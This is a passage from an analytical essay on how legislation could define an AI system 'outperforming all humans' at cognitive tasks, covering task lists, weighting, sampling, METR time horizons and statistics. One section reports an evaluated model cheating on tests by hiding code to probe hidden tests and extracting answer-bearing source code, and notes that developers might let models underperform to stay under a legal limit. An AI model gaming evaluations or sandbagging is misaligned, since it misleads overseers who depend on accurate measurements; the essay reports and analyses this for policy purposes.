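Some researchers think the division between cognitive and physical tasks is unsound. Kremelberg (2019), in *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence*, concludes from neuroscience findings that people need a body to develop advanced cognition, including language, and that AGI will need one too. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A call for embodied AI*, treat perception and action as essential parts of an intelligent agent, along with memory and learning. *From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach* (2023) summarises a theory that puts sensory and motor abilities at the base of a four-level hierarchy and reasoning further up. If this is right, a list of purely cognitive tasks separates abilities that depend on each other.

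Kremelberg's claim is about how a mind acquires its abilities, though, while the threshold depends only on what a system can do. If AI without a body can't think well, it will fail many desk tasks and won't meet the threshold, which is the correct result. Morris and colleagues accept that a system may need experience of the physical world to succeed at some cognitive tasks. One example is the advice of Toner's veteran laboratory scientist, which depends on hands-on experience and counts as cognitive under all three tests. But language models learned to write fluently without a body, so the strongest version of Kremelberg's claim looks doubtful.

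The objection is stronger against the decision test. A surgeon who feels tissue resist may change the plan within a second, with no clear point separating the decision from the movement. The question of whether deciding was the hard part may then have no answer.

Defenders of a cognitive threshold can reply that the law needs only a workable line. Britain's vehicle lighting rules, for example, define the hours of darkness as starting half an hour after sunset, and drivers can follow them even though day turns into night gradually. Burnell and colleagues similarly describe their list of faculties as a practical framework rather than the definitive account of cognition. Scientists do not agree on how to classify the brain's functions, so legislators who waited for agreement might wait indefinitely.

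This reply works only if the law specifies one test, since the three tests classify most of the mixed cases differently. The remote-worker test, which allows only ordinary computer equipment and no physical help from other people, is probably the easiest to apply, because officials can check whether people already do a task that way. It would exclude robotic surgery, most remote driving and manual drone flying, but cover planning operations and directing technicians. It would wrongly exclude some face-to-face skills, such as reading a patient's mood in person, but legislators could add those by name.

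## "Tasks": drawing up the list

A law could define exactly what makes a task cognitive and still not settle which tasks to count. The Statement on Superintelligence refers to "essentially all cognitive tasks" but neither includes nor cites a list of them. Researchers have mainly built such lists from occupations, paid projects, the mental abilities that psychologists study, or a mathematical definition of every possible environment. Measured AI performance varies greatly with the choice of list. In autumn 2025, the best AI system matched or beat professionals at nearly half the tasks on one list of office work, while the best system on a list of freelance projects did so at 2.5% of them.

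### Tasks from occupations

A common starting point is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and the tasks they involve. Morris and colleagues count 232 work activities in it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used it to build *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work.

GDPval covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. From each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages whose work is mostly digital. A language model labelled every O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by O*NET's ratings of their relevance, importance and frequency. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

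Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, experts from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and professionals, and rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's.

That score is more than a year old, and developers have released much stronger models since. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of the test, and GPT-5.5 led it in April with an Elo rating of 1785. Elo ratings rank competitors by how often they beat each other, so this rating alone does not show how many tasks GPT-5.5 does as well as a person.

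GDPval leaves out manual work, as a list of cognitive tasks should, but it also leaves out tasks that require extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. It could include a manager's written plan, for example, but not the conversation in which she persuades her staff to accept it. The instructions also supply all the context, while real employees often have to find out what needs doing. A system could therefore get full marks on GDPval and still fail at much of the work in the same 44 occupations.

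### Samples of paid projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from work that customers had paid for. They used the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers, rather than O*NET, which they found suited long-term occupations better than freelance work.

They removed categories that need physical labour, such as local photography, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also removed work that was hard to check on their platform, such as back-end programming. They then bought samples of past work from the remaining 43 categories and added some unusual projects from elsewhere. After review they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development and data analysis. The projects took professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours.

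Evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index came out, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects. Less than eight months later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1% for Fable 5. The two figures may differ because they use different totals, since 38 of all 240 projects is 15.8%, while 37 of the 230 that the researchers keep private is 16.1%.

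The gap between 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index partly reflects different systems and graders, but the difference in tasks probably explains most of it. A GDPval task is a single piece of work with full instructions, while a Remote Labor Index project is a complete job that takes about four times as long. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both are so self-contained that high scores would not show that AI could do an entire profession.

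### Lists of mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups abilities by how strongly people's scores on different mental tests correlate. One standard version has 16 broad abilities, and they left out six physical or sensory ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). The table gives the scores of two OpenAI models on each ability, out of 10.

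| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The project's website gives scores only for these two models, both now well out of date. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates this type of definition highly for drawing on a century of test design and specifying which people the system has to match.

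The weights within each ability are harder to defend. Planning, which an assessor might test by asking for a 14-day itinerary through three cities, is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, which is tested by drawing circles for 20 seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the scheme a "flat checklist" because a high total can hide a complete lack of long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries alternatives to an ordinary average of the scores, since an extreme weakness in one ability usually impairs a person overall. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its total zero.

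This list also can't show whether a system is superintelligent. A score of 100 means matching a highly proficient, well-educated adult, and the scale stops there. Hendrycks and colleagues repeat Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and provide no test for it.

The framework from Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also has ten abilities, though some differ. It includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), but doesn't treat mathematics and speed, which make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' total, as separate abilities. Burnell and colleagues don't add the ten into one score, so they need no weights. They propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and reporting the percentage it outperforms on each ability. Their most demanding example is a system in the 99th percentile on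 all ten.

Burnell and colleagues have not published scores for any real system, because good tests do not yet exist for several of the abilities. In March 2026 Google announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities they list as having the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided choosing tasks altogether. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines a system's intelligence as its performance across every environment that a computer could simulate:

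Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning anything that receives information and chooses actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, which responds to the agent's actions with new information and rewards.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is never more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
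- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the final score.

An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. A realistic simulation of a contract negotiation would need a very long program, so its weight would be practically zero. Legg and Hutter justified these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this justification.

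The formula gives no practical test either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", so a computer can approach the true value but cannot calculate it exactly. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, so even this definition requires someone to choose a language.

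No system could outperform people in every environment in E. For any system, E includes a one-move game that rewards only a button the system would not press, so anyone who pressed that button would beat the system. A threshold based on E would therefore have to use the weighted score, which would depend mostly on very simple environments.

| List | What it contains | Size | AI score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
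| GDPval | Tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations | 1,320 tasks | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | 240 projects | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 | Center for AI Safety |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Mental abilities of an educated adult | 10 abilities | 57%, GPT-5 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Mental faculties | 10 faculties | None published | Burnell and colleagues |
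| Universal intelligence | All computable environments | Infinite | Not exactly computable | Legg and Veness |

### Splitting and merging tasks

In year 5 of the 200-task example, the system outperforms people at 184 tasks, or 92%. Suppose one of its 16 failures is negotiating a lease. A developer who wanted to stay below a threshold could argue that this is really three tasks: preparing an offer, bargaining, and agreeing the final terms. If the other 15 failures were also divided into three, the list would have 232 tasks and the system's share would fall to 79%, with no change in the system. With each failure split into m parts, the share is:

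share = 184 / (184 + 16 × m)

At m = 12 the share is 49%, so the system would no longer outperform people at even "most" cognitive tasks.

| Change to the list | Tasks won | Tasks on the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 184 | 200 | 92% |
| Each failure split into three | 184 | 232 | 79% |
| Successes merged in pairs | 92 | 108 | 85% |
| Each success split into three | 552 | 568 | 97% |
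| Failures merged into four | 184 | 188 | 98% |

Developers would argue for the changes that lower the share and prosecutors for those that raise it.

Combining or splitting abilities can affect real scores too. The list of 16 human abilities in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* has a single entry for long-term storage and retrieval, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them separately. GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 on storage and 4 out of 10 on retrieval. If they were one ability with the average score of 2, GPT-5 would have 55 points out of 90, or 61% instead of 57%.

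Splitting a failed task can also raise the score if the system can do some of the parts. Suppose the system can prepare an offer and agree final terms but bargains badly, and the other 15 failures also split into three parts, two of which it can do. It would then win 32 of the 48 new tasks, for a total of 216 out of 232, or 93%. On a list of whole projects, like the Remote Labor Index, a system gets no credit for completing only some of the parts.

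Drafters can prevent some of this by giving each task a fixed weight and dividing that weight among its parts whenever someone splits it. The 16 failures take up 30% of working time, and so would the 48 smaller tasks. Equal weights don't prevent the problem, because every new entry gets a full share. Giving equal weights to broad abilities doesn't prevent it either, because people can still argue over whether memory is one ability or two.

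Another option is to define a task as a job that customers pay for separately. That works reasonably well for freelance projects, but it depends on how people write contracts. One homeowner might hire an architect for a whole house, and another might pay separately for the drawings, the structural calculations and the planning application.

### Hours, wages or equal shares

The choice of weights can matter even more than the number of entries. Weighting tasks by working time lowers the system's year 5 score from 92% to 70%, and taking wages into account as well could raise or lower that score. If an hour of the work it fails at pays twice as much as an hour of the rest, that work accounts for 46% of wages, and the system scores 54%. If it pays half as much, the system scores 82%.

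A developer would therefore want tasks weighted by wages if its system is weak at well-paid work, and by hours if it is weak at badly paid work. Equal shares would suit prosecutors in this example because the system fails at only a few tasks, though they take a lot of time. If it failed at many quick tasks, equal shares would suit the developer.

Weighting tasks by wages would also affect whose work the law protected. Replacing nearly all low-paid office workers could add little to a system's score, while taking over the cognitive tasks of far fewer surgeons or lawyers could add more. Weighting by hours would count every worker's time equally, so it would better suit a ban intended to protect jobs. Neither method is a good guide to danger, because very few people spend their time designing pathogens or breaking into power grids, and both methods would give these tasks almost no weight.

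Mazeika and colleagues report both the share of projects a system completes and the total value of those projects. The two measures could differ greatly, because the median project cost $200 but the average was $633. A system that completed only the cheaper half of the projects would have a completion rate of 50% but would earn at most about $24,000 of the $144,000 available, or 17%.

Choosing which tasks to include is a form of weighting too. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated total wages for 831 occupations and selected 44, so the other 787 have a weight of zero.

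### New tasks and tasks nobody has tried

Any list of tasks becomes outdated. Morris and colleagues warn that lists of practical skills may not be stable over time or across cultures, since AI itself may change education and employment. Mazeika and colleagues tried to include emerging kinds of work by hiring freelancers outside Upwork's categories and looking for examples online. A regulator could do the same every few years.

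Updating the list would probably delay a ban, though, as in the earlier example in which people kept thinking of new tasks. Employers have little reason to create jobs for people in work that AI already does better, so most of the new tasks would be ones that people still did better than AI. Freezing the list would avoid the delay, but after ten years a system might outperform people at everything on it and still be worse at much of the work people were doing by then.

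Tasks that no human has tried cause the opposite problem. Burnell and colleagues point out that, unlike people, some AI systems can already perceive the world through lidar, which measures distances with lasers. A list could also include finding every contradiction in a million contracts within an hour. The Statement refers to "cognitive tasks" and doesn't limit these to human ones, and a system arguably outperforms all humans at anything that none of them can attempt. Adding 100 such tasks to the list of 200 would raise the system's share from 92% to 95%, although it had not overtaken people at anything they do.

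One solution is to count only tasks that people have attempted under the same conditions, which is how Burnell and colleagues propose to collect their human results. But Morris and colleagues warn that lists based on human cognition may lead assessors to overlook important skills that only machines have.

### Published, secret and sampled lists

If a regulator published the list, developers could use it to keep their systems' scores low. Under a ban they would have a reason to do so, because failing 11 of the 200 tasks would be enough to stay under a 95% threshold, and the list would show them which tasks to neglect. Developers could also train their systems on the list to raise their scores. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes raise scores by training on data very similar or identical to the test. They suggest rewording questions to check for this, and they treat passing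 a particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a system can do a task.

Keeping the list secret would make both tactics harder. OpenAI has published only 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks, and Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis added a benchmark with a private test set to its main index of AI models. Burnell and colleagues recommend private tests and independent audits of both the tasks and the results.

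A regulator could also keep a very large pool of tasks and draw a random sample for each test. Developers could not prepare for the particular tasks it drew, but the result would be less precise. For a true share p and a sample of n tasks, the standard error, which measures how much the result varies from one sample to another, is:

standard error = √[ p × (1 − p) / n ]

For a system that outperforms people at 92% of the tasks in the pool, a sample of 200 has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. About 95% of such samples would give a result between 88% and 96%, so one test could not reliably show whether the system had passed a 90% or a 95% threshold. Narrowing that range to within one point of 92% would take about 2,800 tasks. Experts took more than an hour on average to grade each GDPval comparison, so testing one system this way would take at least 2,800 expert hours, even with one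 grader per task.

Drafters who used random sampling would still have to decide which tasks belong in the pool and how to divide and weight them. In 2025, random samples of GDPval tasks and of freelance projects would have given very different results. Nor can a sample include work that is too difficult to test. Patwardhan et al. and Mazeika et al. both excluded work that depends on dealing with other people, so a sample from either list would reveal little about AI's ability to persuade or negotiate, which matters a great deal if the aim is to keep AI under human control.

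A sample could also miss rare but important abilities. If a regulator drew 200 skills from the European catalogue of about 14,000, each skill would have about a 1.4% chance of being included. The regulator could test hazardous skills every time, but that would be a separate rule about danger, not a count of cognitive tasks.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Developers usually run their models on their own computers, so they might see the questions during a test, and the regulator would need a steady supply of new ones. A developer facing prison would also have a strong claim to know what the tasks were and to challenge unfair ones.

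A regulator could compromise by treating the list like a school examination, where the syllabus is public but the questions are secret until the day. It could publish the pool, the weights and the sampling method, keep each sample secret until the test was over, and then release it. Publishing the pool would again let developers train on it, but this would matter less if the pool were large and varied enough. A system that was better than anyone else at 14,000 different skills would be very capable, even if its developer had trained it on every one. Even with random sampling, developers could still use the pool to decide which skills to neglect.

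## "Outperform": when a system beats humans at one task

The Statement on Superintelligence requires a system to "significantly outperform all humans", but what that means for any one task would be unclear even with a complete list of tasks. If an AI system is always compared with the best professional at a task, the winner can still depend on whether the comparison is of average performance, worst attempts, speed or price.

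### One task, six measures

In a hypothetical test, the best human translator and an AI system each translate the same 1,000 dosage leaflets for medicines, and examiners score every translation out of 100. The human scores 94 on half of the leaflets and 86 on the other half. The AI scores 95 on 990 leaflets and 10 on the remaining ten, where it gives the wrong dose. Judges who don't know who produced each translation always prefer the one with the higher score.

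| Measure | Human translator | AI system | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90 | 94.15 | AI |
| Leaflets scoring 80 or more | 100% | 99% | Human |
| Lowest score | 86 | 10 | Human |
| Time per leaflet | 1 hour | 2 minutes | AI |
| Cost per leaflet | $60 | $1 | AI |
| Leaflets on which blind judges prefer the work | 1% | 99% | AI |

The AI wins on four measures out of six, but few hospitals would use it unchecked. If a wrong dose costs h dollars on average, each AI leaflet really costs:

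$1 + 1% × h

This equals the translator's $60 when h is $5,900. A wrong dose that puts a patient in hospital could easily cost more than $5,900, while a mistranslated dish on a menu costs almost nothing. With the same scores, the AI would be better than the translator at menus but worse at leaflets.

Whether an AI or a person does better can also depend on the budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person get the same improvement for the same money. METR tested it on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1% gain in speed, a figure METR considers very uncertain. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best were better value than people only for small improvements.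 At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%, while the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%.

### METR's time horizons

METR's better-known measure is the time horizon, introduced in the 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It is a measure of task difficulty, not of how long the model works.

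According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the calculation starts with people. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Most tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve for the chance of success, p, at tasks that take people a time t:

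p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate:

t = h × [(1 − p) / p]^(1/b)

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that when METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two values imply a b of about 0.58, which gives the other rows below.

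| Required success rate | Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | About 2 minutes |
| 99% | About 7 seconds |

The last two rows only illustrate how much the required success rate matters. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short. The curve is also least reliable for very short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

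Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with current AI. One reply is that AI attempts are quick and cheap, so a user can make several. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, have a 97% chance of producing at least one success.

But a system often fails repeatedly at the same tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance on the mixed tasks was 50%, five attempts at each task would raise its overall success rate from 50% to only about 66%. Repetition also helps only if someone can recognise the correct result, which is easy with code but harder with a dosage leaflet.

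A long time horizon doesn't prove that a model is better than a person, either. METR's human times come from successful attempts, so the curve has no human success rate to compare with the model's. A model that completes a ten-hour task half the time is worse than people if they complete it nine times in ten, but better if most people fail. METR's professionals are also not the best in the world, and they start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or freelancer would. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample was small and biased. These human results are reasonable for tracking progress but not for showing that a system beats "all humans".

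Witkin also points to differences between the test and real work that METR itself acknowledged, including that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes. So the test is little help in judging a system's worst-case performance. METR has since found that models do substantially worse when their work is graded as a whole rather than by an automatic check.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest shorter horizons for real work than METR's chart does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, had an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

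Some of that gap comes from how the tasks are timed. A company's own researchers know their projects and might finish a task in a tenth of the time that METR's professionals would need, which shortens the AI's horizon even if the AI is no worse. Naam accepts this but thinks the gap is too large for timing to explain all of it. His figures also do not include how often the researchers would have succeeded.

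METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The tests now include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment. Models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff considered none of the new AI tests that models designed useful. On tasks like these, whether a system outperforms people depends on human judges' opinions.

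### Three estimates for one model

Even when a computer checks the answers, someone has to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) faced this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software.

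The next table compares METR's three estimates with a hypothetical legal limit of 12 hours.

| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Over 12 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and they differ only in how METR scored the cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which made the interval very wide. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Based on other test scores and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

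Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether a model can write the software, because copying the answer doesn't show that it can. But a model that cheats might also have been able to write the software itself, so this method may underestimate it. When testing whether a model is dangerous, extracting hidden files is itself a relevant skill. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Under a ban, a developer would want cheating to count as failure and might have little reason to prevent it, since letting the model cheat would be one way to underperform on a test.

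### A superhuman Go program that loses

The strongest programs for the board game Go have beaten the best professionals since 2016. KataGo, which is free to download, is far stronger than any human in an ordinary game. But in work begun in 2022, researchers trained a rival program to look for KataGo's weaknesses and found playing styles that beat it consistently.

Even amateurs could beat the rival. In one of its styles, it got KataGo to build a ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. A strong amateur then learned this style and also beat KataGo consistently, without a computer's help during the games.

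An amateur can beat the rival, the rival beats KataGo, and KataGo beats any amateur who doesn't know the trick, so the three can't be ranked from best to worst.

KataGo still outperforms people if "outperform" refers to average results. Suppose one player in a thousand knows the style that beats KataGo and wins nine games in ten with it, while KataGo beats everyone else every time. KataGo would then win 99.91% of its games against randomly chosen opponents. But "all humans" includes the player who knows the style, and KataGo would usually lose to that player.

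The literal reading is more convincing for Go than it would be for dosage leaflets. Nobody chooses which leaflets the hypothetical AI receives, so its failure rate stays at 1%. A Go player can steer the game towards KataGo's weakness and make a rare failure the usual result. Negotiation, litigation and computer security also involve opponents who look for weaknesses, so the average result is a poor guide to who would win.

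A court that accepted this would have to accept that a system can lose its superhuman status. KataGo would have outperformed all humans only until people learned the new style, even though its code had not changed. The earlier formulas for crossing times assume that a system keeps its lead.

Researchers have since tried to defend Go programs by training them on the dangerous positions, having them play against attackers and using a different kind of neural network. These defences helped against known styles of attack, but new attackers still found ways to win. Legislators therefore can't assume that developers can remove every such weakness, or that any particular weakness will last.

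### "Significantly outperform" and "match or exceed"

"Significantly" usually means "by a large amount," but statisticians use it for a result that is unlikely to be due to chance. If judges in a blind comparison prefer an AI's work 55% of the time, enough trials will make that result statistically significant, but the margin will still be small.

| Trials | AI preferred | 95% confidence interval |
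|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 45% to 65% |
| 1,000 | 550 | 52% to 58% |
| 10,000 | 5,500 | 54% to 56% |

The first result is consistent with the AI being worse than the person. The other two show that it is better, but few people would call 55% superhuman. A law could set a threshold, such as 60%, and require the whole interval to be above it. If judges preferred the AI in 70 of 100 trials, the interval would run from 61% to 79%, so the AI would pass. No threshold would work for tasks that people already do perfectly.

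The first summary of the Sanders–Casar bill and the definition of AGI that METR considers common both use "match or exceed", which sets a lower standard than "outperform". No finite number of trials can show that two things are exactly equal, so medical researchers instead test whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a small, agreed amount. Suppose the law allowed a shortfall of five percentage points below 50%, and judges preferred the AI in 490 of 1,000 trials. The confidence interval would run from 46% to 52%. The AI would count as matching people because the whole interval is above 45%, but not as outperforming them because the interval includes 50%.

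The 47.6% score on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, includes ties. That suits a "match or exceed" threshold, but a measure of "outperform" should count only the cases in which experts preferred the AI's work.

Detecting rare failures takes more trials than estimating average performance. A system that fails badly 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a bad failure. It takes about 300 trials with no bad failures to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%. Six attempts at a task, the number METR uses, would have only about a 6% chance of revealing a failure that occurs 1% of the time.

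Measurements at the frontier are much less precise than this. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so it was difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used then.

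Changing the tasks can also change the estimate. When METR (2026) adopted a larger task set in January, its time horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. These changes were mostly within the earlier margins of error, but they could have moved a model over a legal limit without any change in the model.

The law would therefore have to specify which end of the interval counts. With a 16-hour limit, Claude Opus 4.6 would be legal if prosecutors had to show that even the lowest plausible value exceeded the limit, but banned if the developer had to show that even the highest plausible value fell within it. A criminal court would normally require the first kind of proof, while a regulator that licensed systems in advance could require the second.

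### Tools for people and tuning for AI

Morris and colleagues compare models with people who have no tools, but acknowledge that this is a simplification, because in practice both people and models use calculators, search engines and code. Any computer would beat a person without a calculator at long division, but that comparison would prove very little.

Letting people use AI can make the human standard too hard to beat. If people could use the system being tested, they could submit its answers unchanged, so the system could win on quality only when people made its work worse, though it could still win on speed and cost. If people could use only older AI systems, the standard would rise with every new release. One workable rule would be to allow any tools that were common before a fixed date, such as the end of 2021, when few people used language models in their work.

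KataGo shows why the rule should cover preparation as well as the test. The amateur who beat it had no computer during the games, but he had learned a style of play that a computer had discovered. Excluding him would be odd, since most professional players now study with Go programs. However, including him means a system's status could depend on which of its weaknesses other programs have found.

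The AI side needs a similar rule for tuning. METR first tries a model on a small practice set, chooses the software that lets it use tools, and fixes faults unrelated to its ability. It then runs the real test on different tasks, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. This is a fair compromise, because poor software may make a model look weaker than it is, but unlimited tuning would measure the engineers' skill as much as the model's. The set-up can greatly affect results. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning, the same model has two very different scores depending on the set-up.

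Researchers who study human baselines mostly recommend testing people and AI under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues recommend this, and METR generally gives people the same instructions and resources as the AI. Morris and colleagues think comparing AI with experts is especially useful for skills that affect safety or the economy, while results for average adults are easier to get. Publishing how often people failed, as well as how long they took, would fill the main gap in time horizons.

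### What a legal test would have to specify

A workable rule might be that a system outperforms people at a task if blind judges prefer its work to that of leading professionals in at least 60% of new trials, with the whole confidence interval above 60%, and if it makes serious errors no more often than the professionals do. The rule would also have to specify how many trials are necessary, which tools each side may use, how much tuning is acceptable and how to score cheating. For tasks with opponents, it would have to specify whether the opponents may prepare for the particular system and whether a newly discovered weakness changes an official result.

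The AI that translates leaflets would easily pass the first part of this test but fail the second. That is the right result if the law is about replacing translators, because a hospital would still need a human translator.

A ban that covered only reliable systems would exempt an AI that breaks into a power company's network on just 5% of its attempts. With 100 independent attempts, that AI would have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once, so the exemption would be a mistake if the law were meant to prevent attacks. Legislators worried about attacks should measure a system's best attempt, while those worried about jobs should measure its typical performance and how badly it fails at its worst.

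## Tasks with a ceiling and tasks valued because humans do them

AI systems can never outperform people at some tasks, even in a fair comparison. Nobody can beat a person who plays noughts and crosses perfectly, and no computer can serve on a jury while the law reserves that job for people. If a ban's task list included either of these, a literal "all tasks" threshold would never be met, however capable AI became.

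### Human-ceiling tasks

A human-ceiling task is one at which some people already reach the best possible result. For example, a noughts and crosses player who makes no mistakes never loses, and two such players always draw. Adding seven and five and explaining what a short, clear sentence means are also human-ceiling tasks. An AI can match the best people at these tasks but can't outperform them, so the claim that a system outperforms all humans at every task on a list that includes such tasks is logically false.

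A computer can still give the answer faster and more cheaply, so whether a task has a ceiling depends on what the test measures. If speed counts, a pocket calculator beats everyone at seven plus five. Drafters could use speed to break ties on such tasks, but a person who answers in a second has done everything most people want from the task.

The problem extends to tasks that experts do perfectly most of the time. Suppose a law requires blind judges to prefer the AI's work in at least 60% of trials, and the best professional produces a perfect result in a share c of them. Against an AI that never makes a mistake, the judges have nothing to choose between in those trials and pick each side about half the time. In the remaining trials they prefer the AI:

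share preferring the AI = (1 − c) + c / 2 = 1 − c / 2

This reaches 60% only if c is 80% or less. If the professional is perfect nine times in ten, the best possible AI scores 55% and fails the test. Adding up a restaurant bill, proofreading a short letter and transcribing a clear recording are probably tasks of this kind.

People can't always tell whether they have reached a task's ceiling. In 2007 researchers proved that draughts ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, so a person who draws against a flawless program has achieved the best result available. Nobody has a similar proof for chess, so nobody knows how far the best players are from perfection.

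### Tasks that depend on who does them

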